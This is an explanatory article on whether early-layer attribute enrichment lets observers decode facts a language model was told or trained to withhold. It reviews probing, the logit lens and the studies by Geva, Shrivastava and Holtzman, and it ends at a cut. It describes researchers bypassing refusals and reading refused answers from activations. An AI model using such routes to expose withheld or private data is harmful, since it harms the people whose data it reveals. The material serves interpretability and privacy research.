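# Can early-layer attribute enrichment leak information a language model was told to withhold?

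## What is withheld, from whom, and what counts as a leak

Attribute enrichment is the process by which a language model's early layers add many stored facts about a person, place or thing to the model's internal representation of its name. A model that reads "France" may add the capital, currency and continent before it reads which of these the user wants. This helps with ordinary question answering, but it may be a problem when someone has told the model to withhold one of those facts. It matters for keeping secrets, protecting people's privacy, and letting inspectors detect when a model deceives.

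Judging whether enrichment undermines any of these requires distinguishing three claims: that a withheld fact is present inside the model, that the model uses it, and that an outsider can learn it. Researchers test these claims in different ways, and even convincing evidence for the first may not establish the other two.

### How a transformer builds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "her" can take in what the model has computed at "Marie Curie" a sentence earlier.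 In models that generate text, attention runs only backwards, so nothing later in the prompt can change what the model has already computed at an earlier token. The MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. It projects the vector into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge. Much of what a model learned in training is stored in the weights of its MLPs.

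Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds to it. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at some position after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the vector after the attention step. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its values at particular layers and tokens activations or hidden states. Whatever an early layer writes into the stream stays there for every later layer to read, unless some later component happens to cancel it. The activation that matters most for enrichment is the subject representation, the vector at the last token of an entity's name. Because attention runs backwards, that is the first position at which the whole name is available.

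After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the final vector $h_L$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $P = \text{softmax}(W_U h_L)$. The model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again.

### Reading a vector

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a property from activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model's vector for a country carries its population. They run the model on a neutral sentence about each of many countries, save the vector at the end of each sentence, and attach the true population to it. Then they fit the probe on some of the countries and test it on the rest. The linear version that Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*,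 use has a closed form,

$$\hat{w} = (A^{\top}A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^{\top}y,$$

in which the rows of $A$ are the saved vectors, $y$ holds the values to predict, and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. If the probe does well on countries it has not met, the vectors carry information about population. A large, flexible probe can also do well by picking up accidental patterns, so careful researchers keep probes simple and run a control. They assign labels at random, train the probe again, and subtract its accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real ones.

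Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is there. The probe is a second program, which the researchers have attached to the first. The layers above may never read the direction in the vector that the probe found, and Barez and colleagues speak of "leftover" information from earlier processing. Networks also encode properties incidentally, as *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) argues, so a high score is a poor guide to what a network relies on. To test for use, researchers have to interfere. One method, amnesic probing, subtracts from the activation its component along the probe's direction $w$,

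$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\|w\|^{2}}\,w,$$

and checks whether the model now behaves differently. Another, activation patching, copies that component from a run on one input into a run on a different input and checks whether the output shifts to match. A change in behaviour is evidence of use. No change is harder to read, since the model may hold a second copy of the information somewhere else. A failed probe does not prove absence either: the information may sit in a form that a simple probe cannot pick up.

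The logit lens takes a vector from an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if the model had stopped there, $\text{logits}_{\ell} = W_U h_{\ell}$, to produce a ranked list of words. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. It needs no training, and researchers can use it to study secrets without knowing in advance what to look for, whereas they have to train a probe for one particular property. However, intermediate layers may not keep information in the format that the output matrix expects. Early layers in particular tend to yield diffuse lists, and a secret can be present without its name appearing near the top. If a word does appear there, someone could recover that information from the vector, but, as with a probe, this does not show that the model acts on it.

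### What a model may have to withhold

The oldest case is a stored fact, which the model learned in training and its developer then trained it to refuse to reveal. Shrivastava and Holtzman use questions such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Often no reliable figure exists, so the model is withholding the number it would otherwise have given, whether or not that number is accurate. They distinguish two ways of getting at it. Generative access means getting the model to write the answer, for instance with a jailbreak, a prompt that circumvents the refusal training. Representational access means reading the answer from the hidden states while the model processes something innocuous.

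Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, use "in-context secret" to mean private data that sits alongside the user's requests in the text the model is processing, such as a credential, a calendar or a health record. The weights contain nothing about this data, and the protection is usually a sentence in the same prompt telling the model not to reveal it. Enrichment draws on the weights, so it cannot by itself supply a password that appears only in the prompt.

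The withheld information can also include attributes that the model has inferred about the user. The user never stated them, and often no instruction covers them specifically. Shrivastava and Holtzman describe a case in which a person mentions their occupation and asks what to study next. A model with a stored association between that occupation and low intelligence might apply it to the user and steer them towards an easier degree without ever mentioning why.

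### Who is looking

A text-only observer sees only what the model writes. Most chatbot users are in this position. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that a developer's instructions exist. Neither users nor developers see the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer, except perhaps in summary. That was the position in October 2025; OpenAI announced a revised text a year later in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. A secret in the hidden reasoning is therefore visible to the company but not to its customers.

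Some programming interfaces also return the probabilities of at least the leading candidates for each token. A second observer, who sees these probabilities as well as the text, can learn what the model nearly wrote. If a forbidden word had a one in fifty chance of coming next but the model drew another, this observer could still see the forbidden word among the candidates.

An activation-level observer can read the hidden states. This could be an auditor with the developer's cooperation or anyone running an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download. It could also be the server in split inference, where the user's device runs the first few layers and sends the resulting vectors to the server, which runs the rest. Fairoze and colleagues restrict their attacker to sampled text and point out that whatever such an attacker can extract is a lower bound on what someone with access to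 the internals could extract.

### Decodable, used, expressed

These observers matter because a leak comes in degrees. A withheld fact is decodable if an observer with access to the model's activations can recover it, used if it changes the model's behaviour, and expressed if someone can infer it from the output.

Suppose a clinic uses a language model to answer its appointments line. Its prompt contains the record of a patient, Anna Reyes, including a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a prescription for metformin. The prompt also includes an instruction not to disclose the diagnosis to callers. A man who says he is her brother calls to move her appointment.

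Suppose the assistant offers the brother Tuesday at ten, as it would have for a patient with a sprained ankle. An engineer at the clinic who has trained a probe on other patients' records could still recover "diabetes" from the vector at "Reyes" when the brother says the name. The diagnosis is decodable, but the assistant has neither used nor revealed it. Now suppose the assistant also reserves a double-length slot in the clinic's calendar because of the diagnosis. It has used the diagnosis, but the brother still hears only "Tuesday at ten" and learns nothing about it. A temporary receptionist who sees the calendar and knows which patients get double slots might work it out. Finally, suppose the assistant tells the brother that a morning would be best because his sister will have to fast and should bring her glucose readings. He now knows she has diabetes, even though the assistant never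 used the word.

The automated judges in most privacy tests look for a secret that appears word for word, in paraphrase or by direct implication. Fairoze and colleagues object that the length, formatting and style of a reply may vary with the secret too. They define a leak using a game in which a challenger draws a context $c$ and keeps it hidden. The attacker sends $k$ prompts, sees $k$ replies, and guesses the answer to a yes-or-no question about the context, $\phi(c)$, such as whether this patient has diabetes. The replies leak information if the attacker guesses right more often than the base rate alone would allow, even if they sound discreet. Refusals count as replies, so an assistant that says "I can't discuss her diagnosis" only for patients who have one reveals which patients have a diagnosis.

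The clinic might delete the diagnosis from the record but leave the prescription. Enrichment could matter here even for an in-context secret. The model's weights store the fact that doctors prescribe metformin mainly for type 2 diabetes, and its early layers may retrieve that association when they process the drug's name. The activations would then encode the diagnosis even though the record no longer includes it.

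What each observer learns from the same internal fact differs from case to case:

| What happens in the assistant | The caller, who sees text | Someone who also sees probabilities | Someone who reads activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis is decodable and has no effect on the output | learns nothing | learns nothing | can recover it |
| The diagnosis makes "glucose" a likelier next word, but the assistant happens to write another | learns nothing from this reply | gets a hint | can recover it |
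| The assistant mentions fasting and glucose readings | can infer it | can infer it | can recover it |

Some of the people in the right-hand column already have access to the information. The clinic's own engineer can open the record without using a probe. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on a prompt they wrote already knows any secret in that prompt, though they may not know a stored fact that the developer trained the model to refuse to reveal. In split inference, however, the patient's device sends the server vectors instead of text so that the server won't have access to the record, and a diagnosis that can be read from those vectors defeats that purpose. An auditor who suspects a model of concealing something relies on being able to read it from the model's internal vectors.

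### Is confidentiality shallow?

One view is that instructions and refusal training suppress only the expression of what the model has already loaded. Shrivastava and Holtzman apply a version of this view to stored facts, arguing that instruction-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, suppresses the direct expression of harmful information without removing it. They connect this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gains its knowledge in its initial training and later training mostly teaches style. An instruction in a prompt seems to have an even shallower effect, since it does not change the weights. If it comes after the name, it cannot undo the loading at the name, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If it comes before, it could affect the loading, but whether it does has to be tested. On this view, a withheld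 fact is in the residual stream, where any later layer can use it, so it may still influence a recommendation or a choice of words even if the model never states it.

The opposing view is that information inside a model has not leaked until someone can read it. People can know a secret and still keep it. According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), they do so mainly by judging what is appropriate to say in a given setting, rather than by failing to memorise it. The paper draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which the expectation of privacy depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it passes. If the recipient were Anna Reyes's own doctor instead of the brother, the same sentence about glucose readings would be good care. An assistant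 without the diagnosis anywhere in its activations could not help the doctor, and might not even recognise which of the brother's questions to deflect. The paper supports this view only in part, because it also questions whether language models can judge context well, though models have improved a great deal since 2022.

The two views conflict less often than they seem to. If the observer is the brother on the telephone, a successful probe is not enough to support the first view without a route from the activations to the text and evidence that the diagnosis actually reaches the text that way. The split-inference server can read the vectors if they are legible, which already meets the second view's condition for a leak. The hard cases are those in which a fact has some effect on the output, but nobody yet knows whether the effect is large enough for an observer to infer the fact from it.

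## How facts about an entity are loaded before the question

A fact learned in training is stored in a model's weights, and it can influence a reply only after some layer brings it into the activations. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happens and is the source of the idea of attribute enrichment. Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", early layers, mainly their MLPs, add many facts about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, here ownership, is then passed to the final position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Attention in the upper layers uses that information to extract "Apple" from the vector at the name. The early enrichment step matters most for secrecy because it can include facts the user never asks about.

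### Tracing a fact through the layers

Geva and colleagues studied two open models, GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They took about 1,200 prompts for each from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements that break off before the last word, and kept only those the model completed correctly.

The researchers tested when information reaches the final position by stopping that position from attending to chosen earlier tokens, over a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measuring how much less likely the right answer became. They call this attention knockout. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the drop occurring when they were blocked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final position before information from the name.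 The final position relies mostly on the name's last token, because the model usually still made the same prediction when only the rest of the name was blocked. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout on English and non-English prompts and found that the name and the relation both reached the final position between layers 10 and 20.

To see what the vector at the name contains, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens and looked at the 50 top-ranked tokens. For Joe Montana, a retired American football player, GPT-J's list included "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". To measure this across all subjects, they gathered Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning each one, removed common words, and checked how many of the 50 tokens were among the roughly 1,100 left. This share, called the attributes rate, was close to 50% in both models. Tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of about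 50,000 would match about 2% of the time. However, a match shows only that a word is related to the subject, not that it is true of it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Very little of this comes from the name's tokens. Before any layer has run, the average of their vectors gave an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. To find out what adds the rest, the researchers used sublayer knockout, setting the output of ten consecutive MLPs or ten consecutive attention sublayers to zero at the name, then measuring the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. Knocking out the early MLPs reduced the rate by about 88%, while knocking out attention reduced it by less than 30%.

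They then looked at what attention adds to the final position, and counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked token in an addition was the model's eventual answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. The rates for MLPs were lower, at 31.3% and 41%. Blocking attention to the name reduced GPT-2's rate from 68.2% to 30.2%. When the researchers patched in an early version of the name's vector, from before most of the enrichment, for the later attention layers to read, the extraction rate fell by up to half. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe would be, because it shows that the model uses what its early layers load, at least when the prompt calls for it.

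### Supplied early, readable later

The early layers supply the facts, but they are easiest to find with the logit lens in the middle and upper layers. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the lens's list of top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 began with "Jr", "Sr" and "era". By layer 35, the list included "Hockey", "NHL", "Rangers" and "Canucks". Part of the difference may come from the logit lens itself, which is a poor approximation in early layers.

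Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, got around this problem by testing whether the model itself could use the vectors. They took the name's vectors at some layer, pasted them into every higher layer, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Across 2,000 prompts on each of two newer open models, the earliest layer at which this worked averaged 4.6 out of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 out of 36 in Qwen3 8B. These layer numbers aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's, but a fact seems to be usable well before the logit lens would show it.

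Even when extraction happens, the right answer may rank low among the tokens read at the entity's name. Geva and colleagues found that its average rank there was 999.5, whereas it was, by definition, first in what attention passed to the final position. An average can hide a lot of variation, and 1,000th out of 50,000 is still far better than chance. But someone who read only the top 50 tokens at "Beats Music" might see plenty about music and technology and miss the owner, even if it is encoded there.

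One reason may be that the vector at the name does not hold the whole fact. Each attention sublayer consists of several heads, each with its own weights. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights already linked part of the name to the answer. One such head linked "iPod" to "Apple". In those cases, the name's vector may work partly as a lookup key, and the head supplies some of the content. An auditor who has the weights can apply the same head to the vector, but someone who intercepts only the vector would have to train their own decoder.

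Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest set of layers that a name has to pass through before the model can answer. The set usually included several layers, often with gaps between them, which suggests that the loading doesn't happen at a single point. In over 80% of cases they also found a different set that worked, typically ending much deeper in the network (around layer 14 in LLaMA and 18 in Qwen). They could not tell whether the models use these alternative routes normally or only when someone interferes, but the routes could hinder attempts to remove a fact where it is loaded.

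### Heads that extract what nobody asked for

On Geva and colleagues' account, the final position extracts only the attribute that the question is about. If that were the whole mechanism, a loaded secret would stay at the name until a question was about it. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that extraction is less selective than that. They studied 106 hand-written prompts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could multiply what a single head adds at the final position by the unembedding matrix to see which words that head makes more likely. They could also split each head's contribution by the token it came from.

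Some attention heads attend mostly to the relation and raise the score of every answer of the right kind. On "The Colosseum is in the country of", they raise Italy, but also Spain. Others, which the paper calls subject heads, attend mostly to the name and raise facts about the subject, such as Italy and Rome. A mixed group does both, and MLPs also raise answers of the right kind. Italy scores highest because all of these mechanisms raise it, so no single one has to be very selective.

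Subject heads extract the same attributes whatever relation the prompt asks about. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score for "basketball". Only the word "Fact:" comes before the name in these prompts, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector at "Jordan" is therefore the same, with basketball already loaded, whether the prompt goes on to ask about his country or his sport.

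Chughtai and colleagues list where such unrequested facts end up among all the possible next tokens (counting from 0, so the top answer has rank 0):

| Prompt | Top answer | Facts the prompt did not ask for, with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football | quarterback (4), NFL (23), Gisele Bündchen (34) |
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Italy | Rome (2), ancient (33), ruins (97) |
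| Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of | Cambridge | CBE (30), England (31), cosmology (46) |
| England has the capital city of | London | Queen Elizabeth (219), English (236), football (337) |

Some of these can easily be explained without misfiring. Rome is so closely tied to Italy that anything that raises one will tend to raise the other. Gisele Bündchen, Brady's former wife, is a better example of misfiring, since she has nothing to do with which sport he plays. Even so, a rank of 34 may correspond to a tiny probability, and the table doesn't show where her name would rank for another quarterback as a baseline. The evidence from individual heads is stronger, because the same head can be seen doing the same thing under different questions. Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model, but they did not measure how much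 each type matters, and they concede that the boundaries between types are somewhat arbitrary.

A fact that nobody asked for can change the probabilities of the next word, even if the model almost never says it. This is one way a secret that can be decoded from the model's internal states might also affect its output.

### Instruction tuning and newer models

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are trained only to predict text, but most people use models with further training, which might have reduced this loading. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared the base model LLaMA-7b with ten instruction-tuned versions of it. All ten had a higher attributes rate at the name than the base model. The rate peaked at around 30% and declined after layer 25. Fierro et al. attribute the lower peak to probable differences in their Wikipedia extracts and prompts.

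Extraction followed a different pattern. The base model had one of the highest extraction rates, and several tuned models extracted less while loading more. This result fits the view that later training changes a model's output more than the information it has available, and so do the probing studies that recover facts a model refuses to state. But the result is weak support because the tuned models were trained on general instruction data, not trained to keep secrets. Fierro and colleagues also gave them different prompts from the base model, which may explain some of the gap.

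The roles of MLPs and attention depend on the model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. In one test they added noise to the name, which spoils the answer, and then restored the output of one component at a time to see which brought the answer back. In GPT models and most LLaMA models, early MLPs mattered most, as Geva and colleagues had found. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention at the last token of the name mattered more.

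Other tests by Choe and colleagues complicate this. When they disabled the single most important attention layer in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the effect on recall shrank by only 8%, against 84% for the most important MLP layer. They think information had flowed around the blocked attention layer, and when they zeroed five consecutive layers instead, early attention again mattered in Qwen. There were also exceptions, as LLaMA-3.2-3B behaved more like Qwen in the zeroing test and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The finding that early layers enrich the last token of the name carries over, but the finding that MLPs do nearly all of this enrichment does not.

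*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarises recent work as showing that several mechanisms contribute to recall, at the entity's name, at the words for the relation and at the final position. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example, using a version of the logit lens that can show names several tokens long. On the text "The City of Lights iconic landmark", this lens shows Paris at the nickname and the Eiffel Tower at "landmark". Some facts may therefore enter the activations only when the prompt refers to them, and an observer who looks only at the name would miss them.

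### An instruction that comes after the name

All the models in these experiments process text from left to right, and this places an exact limit on what a question or a secrecy instruction can do. Let $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be the tokens of a prompt and let the name end at position $n$. With $h_{i,\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the residual-stream equation becomes

$$h_{i,0} = E(x_i), \qquad h_{i,\ell} = h_{i,\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{1,\ell-1}, \dots, h_{i,\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{i,\ell}),$$

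where $E$ turns a token into its starting vector. The starting vector at position $i$ depends only on $x_i$ (and, in some models, on the position). Now suppose that after layer $\ell-1$ every vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position. Layer $\ell$ builds the vector at position $i$ from the vectors at positions 1 to $i$ and nothing else, so the result still depends only on $x_1, \dots, x_i$. By induction this holds at every layer, and in particular

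$$h_{n,\ell} = f_{\ell}(x_1, \dots, x_n).$$

Two prompts that are identical up to the end of the name give identical vectors at the name in every layer, even if one continues "lives in the city of" and the other "has an illness that you must never reveal". In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) express the same result as zero mutual information between the vector at a position and the later text, once the text up to that position is fixed.

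A later instruction can still change how the model uses the name. An attention head at a later position $t$ sums terms of the form $\alpha_{t,j} W h_{j,\ell-1}$, where the matrix $W$ determines what the head copies and the weight $\alpha_{t,j}$ is how strongly it attends to position $j$. This weight depends on the vector at $t$, which can carry information from the instruction. The instruction might bring the weight on the name close to zero, or later layers might add something that cancels what the head copied. Either would keep the fact out of the text while leaving it in the vector at the name.

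Ok and Lee also show that models use information less well when it comes late in the prompt. They gave 21 open models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% with the passage first to 54.5% with the passage after the question and options. That is nearly the same as with no passage, even though the final position could attend to everything. Copying the options' vectors from the passage-first run into the passage-last run recovered 6 points. A short instruction is much simpler to apply than a passage, so this doesn't show that late secrecy instructions fail.

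The limit also applies to FalconMamba-7B, which processes text from left to right without attention and had an even larger gap between the two orders. Dream, a diffusion language model in which tokens within a block can attend in both directions, had almost no gap. In a model like Dream, a later instruction could change the vector at an earlier name.

### A toy example

Suppose a model has learned in training about an invented man, Tomas Lind, and that its vectors have just three numbers, one each for city, job and illness. The first number is positive for Oslo and negative for Lima, the second is positive for pilot and negative for baker, and the third is positive for asthma and negative for diabetes. A zero means the model has not loaded that fact.

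At "Lind" the vector starts at $(0, 0, 0)$. The MLP in the first layer adds $(2, 0, 1)$ and the MLP in the second adds $(0, -1, 2)$, so

$$h = (0,0,0) + (2,0,1) + (0,-1,2) = (2,-1,3).$$

Before it processes the next word, the model has loaded the facts that Lind lives in Oslo, works as a baker and has asthma.

The prompt continues "lives in the city of". One head copies the city number, which adds 2 to the score for "Oslo" and takes 2 from "Lima". Another head responds to the word "city" and adds 2 to both. A third behaves like Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads and copies a fifth of the illness number, whatever the question. This adds 0.6 to "asthma" and takes 0.6 from "diabetes". If these are the only four words available, the softmax gives:

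| Next word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 4 | 94.2% |
| Lima | 0 | 1.7% |
| asthma | 0.6 | 3.1% |
| diabetes | −0.6 | 0.9% |

The model will almost certainly write "Oslo", so a reader will learn nothing about Lind's health. But the model gives "asthma" more than three times the probability of "diabetes", and the reverse would be true if Lind had diabetes. Someone who sees the probabilities can guess which illness he has from a question about where he lives.

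If we put the sentence "Do not mention his illness" between the name and the question, the vector at "Lind" is still $(2, -1, 3)$. At best, the instruction stops the third head from copying anything, and both illnesses get a score of 0 and a probability of 1.7% each. The probabilities then don't reveal his illness, but anyone who can read the vector can still find the 3.

If the same sentence comes before the name, attention at "Lind" can bring in information from it, and the MLPs may then add different numbers. Under this architecture, the result could still be $(2, -1, 3)$, but it could also be $(2, -1, 0)$, with the illness never loaded, or $(2, -1, 5)$, because the instruction brought up illness.

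In a real model, the directions are less separate than they are here. Chughtai and colleagues found the same heads handling closely related facts, such as France and Paris, and suspect that the model stores them in overlapping directions. Suppressing one fact at a name could then weaken others, or leave enough of a related fact for someone to infer the suppressed one.

### An instruction that comes before the name

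In a typical chatbot, the developer's instructions come before the user's first message. A secrecy instruction in them therefore comes before any name the user types, so the strict limit does not apply.

The evidence on whether such an instruction changes the loading is so far only indirect. Many CounterFact prompts put the relation first ("The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is"), so the model already has the question when it reaches the name. Geva and colleagues split their prompts by order and found that information left the name in the same range of layers either way. Hochman and colleagues saw no strong effect of order on the layers a name has to pass through, but they had few prompts with the name first. Both results concern when the model loads and moves a fact, so an earlier question could still change which facts it loads, or how strongly.

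Popovič and Färber's experiments hint that the vector for an entity's name may absorb information from earlier text. They had instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models copy out a sentence and fill in its blanks, so the relation appeared in the context before the models wrote the first name. Just before the second name, a probe predicted which of five relations the sentence expressed. It was right about 90% of the time using everything the attention heads had gathered, and about 65% of the time using only what they had taken from the last token of the first name. Guessing would give 20%. However, the kind of entity also narrows down the relation (a film is more likely to have a director than a spouse), and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

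Earlier text can change later vectors and so affect answers. When Ok and Lee put the passage first but stopped the answer options from attending to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. But their passages supply information the model needs, whereas a secrecy instruction would have to hold back information stored in the weights.

Order also matters within a single conversation, because each mention of a name gets its own vector. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives the model the whole prompt twice, so that tokens in the second copy can attend to everything in the first. Accuracy improved on 47 of 70 tests and got worse on none. The paper adds that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request on their own. In the clinic's prompt, "Reyes" may appear in the patient record before the instruction not to disclose her diagnosis. When her brother says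 the name on the phone, the model computes a new vector for it, which can reflect the instruction. The vector in the record does not change, and later tokens can still attend to it.

Chughtai and colleagues suggested a more direct test as future work, using the prompt "Never say 'Paris'. The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". On an open-weight model, a researcher could compare the vector at "Tower" after this instruction with the vector at "Tower" after a harmless sentence of the same length. However, the instruction puts the word "Paris" in the prompt, and attention could carry it to "Tower", so a probe that found Paris there might be detecting the instruction instead of the stored fact. Using "Never say which city a landmark is in" would avoid that.

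## Probing studies of refused facts and forbidden concepts

The recall experiments used facts that the models were free to state. To test whether withheld material also appears in the activations, researchers have trained probes on models that refuse certain questions or are instructed to avoid a subject. These studies report that the material is easy to decode, but whether this is evidence of enrichment depends on the text the model had processed when the researchers saved its activations. If that text was only a neutral sentence about an entity, anything the probe finds beyond the name itself must have come from the weights. An instruction that names the forbidden subject already puts it in the prompt, so a probe could decode it without any enrichment.

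In *Who's asking?* (2024), an early study of refusals, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues worked mainly with the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They found that even when the model refused a harmful request, its earlier layers often still encoded the content it withheld. They concluded that safety training adds safeguards at particular layers and does not remove the capability throughout the network. However, the model had read the request, so the content may have formed in response to it. Their automated rater also checked only whether a response began to answer or showed willingness to answer, not whether it was correct. The result supports the view that refusal is shallow, but it does not show that a name alone is enough for the model to encode refused material.

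### Reading a refused answer from a name

Shrivastava and Holtzman tested this more directly. They gave three small chat models (gemma-2-9b-it, gemma-2-2b-it and Yi-6B-Chat) the sentence "This document describes [entity]" and saved the last token's vector at every layer. The sentence ends with the entity's name, so this vector is the subject representation, and the sentence contains no sign that a question will follow.

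The entities were 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders from 1989 to 2023, and 1,000 fictional names. For each type, the researchers wrote roughly a dozen questions with numerical answers, such as the percentage of people in an occupation who have a criminal record. They bypassed the models' refusals, extracted the number from each answer, and trained a linear probe to predict that number from the vector. They then compared the probe's predictions with the model's answers for entities excluded from the probe's training data.

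For gemma-2-9b-it, the correlation was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. Probes on the other two models did noticeably worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Correlations were highest on average for countries, and the correlation for a country's average IQ was above 0.8 across the models.

These correlations are high enough to rank entities well, but less impressive as a way of recovering one particular answer. Suppose a model's answers typically lie 10 points from their average, so that someone who always guesses the average will typically be wrong by 10 points. A probe whose predictions have correlation $r$ with the answers will, at best, typically be wrong by

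$$10\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

which is 7.1 points when $r = 0.7$ and 4.4 points when $r = 0.9$.

The models also did not refuse every question equally often. These are the refusal rates for four of the questions about occupations:

| Question | gemma-2-9b-it | gemma-2-2b-it | Yi-6B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of substance abuse | 100% | 99.9% | 26% |
| Average IQ | 80% | 84% | 22% |
| Percentage of women | 10% | 100% | 7% |
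| Yearly income | 0% | 100% | 93% |

The evidence about withheld facts comes from probing for attributes such as IQ and substance abuse. Probing gemma-2-9b-it for its estimate of accountants' earnings does not reveal withheld information, because the model gives that estimate when asked.

Shrivastava and Holtzman report the correlation for whichever layer did best on the held-out entities. The highest of several dozen noisy correlations tends to overstate the true value, especially for countries, where there are few test entities. Reporting the best layer's correlation also leaves open how early the information appears, which matters more for enrichment. The figure would look the same whether the probe worked best in layer 5 or near the top of the network. The study therefore shows that many refused answers can be decoded at the name, but not that the early layers put them there.

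### Transfer from base models

Base models, which have had no instruction-tuning, answer these questions without refusing. Shrivastava and Holtzman trained a second set of probes on the base versions of the three models, using their vectors to predict their answers. They then applied these probes to the chat models' vectors and compared the predictions with the chat models' answers.

For many attributes, particularly those of countries, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. They did worse on political figures and fictional names, often where the original probes had also done badly. Where transfer works, instruction-tuning seems to have left the information in much the same place in the vector. This fits Fierro and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models encode at least as many related words in their representation of a name as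 their base models do. Someone who can run both models could therefore train a probe on the base model, without first getting the chat model to answer.

### The model's answers and the truth

Shrivastava and Holtzman trained their probes on the models' own answers, which may not be accurate, so a correlation of 0.9 does not mean that an observer could learn the real rate of substance abuse among roofers.

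This matters most for privacy, because probes did worse on political figures and fictional names than on countries and occupations, and private individuals are more like the former. A model has read a great deal about Norway and nurses but probably nothing about Anna Reyes, the patient in the clinic example, so its early layers have little to add beyond what her name suggests. There are no facts about the people with fictional names, so a probe that predicts the model's answers about them is probably picking up associations with the name, such as sex or nationality. Someone who intercepted the vector for "Anna Reyes" might learn what the model would guess about her, but nothing from her medical record. The guess could still harm her, especially if someone believed it.

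The models might also have made up their numbers only when pressed. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested this by training more probes on vectors from the bypass prompts. If the answers formed only at that stage, these probes should have done much better than the ones trained on the neutral sentence. With one of the two bypass methods, correlations rose by more than 0.1 in nearly every case. With the other, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.9. They call the improvement surprisingly small and suggest that the models were drawing on attributes already present at the name. That is plausible for attributes whose correlations were already high, but the consistent rise of more than 0.1 with the first method suggests that the prompts helped shape some of the answers.

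### Could the probe be rebuilding the answer?

A probe can predict a refused answer even if the model never loaded that attribute. Suppose a model has learned nothing about substance abuse by occupation, and when pressed it estimates the rate $y$ from an occupation's pay $p$ and physical danger $d$:

$$y = a - bp + cd.$$

If the vector $h$ carries pay along one direction and danger along another, so that $p = h^{\top}w_p$ and $d = h^{\top}w_d$, then

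$$y = a + h^{\top}(-b\,w_p + c\,w_d).$$

A linear probe can find the combined direction in brackets and predict the answers perfectly. It reconstructs them from two pieces of public information, and the model had stored no fact about substance abuse.

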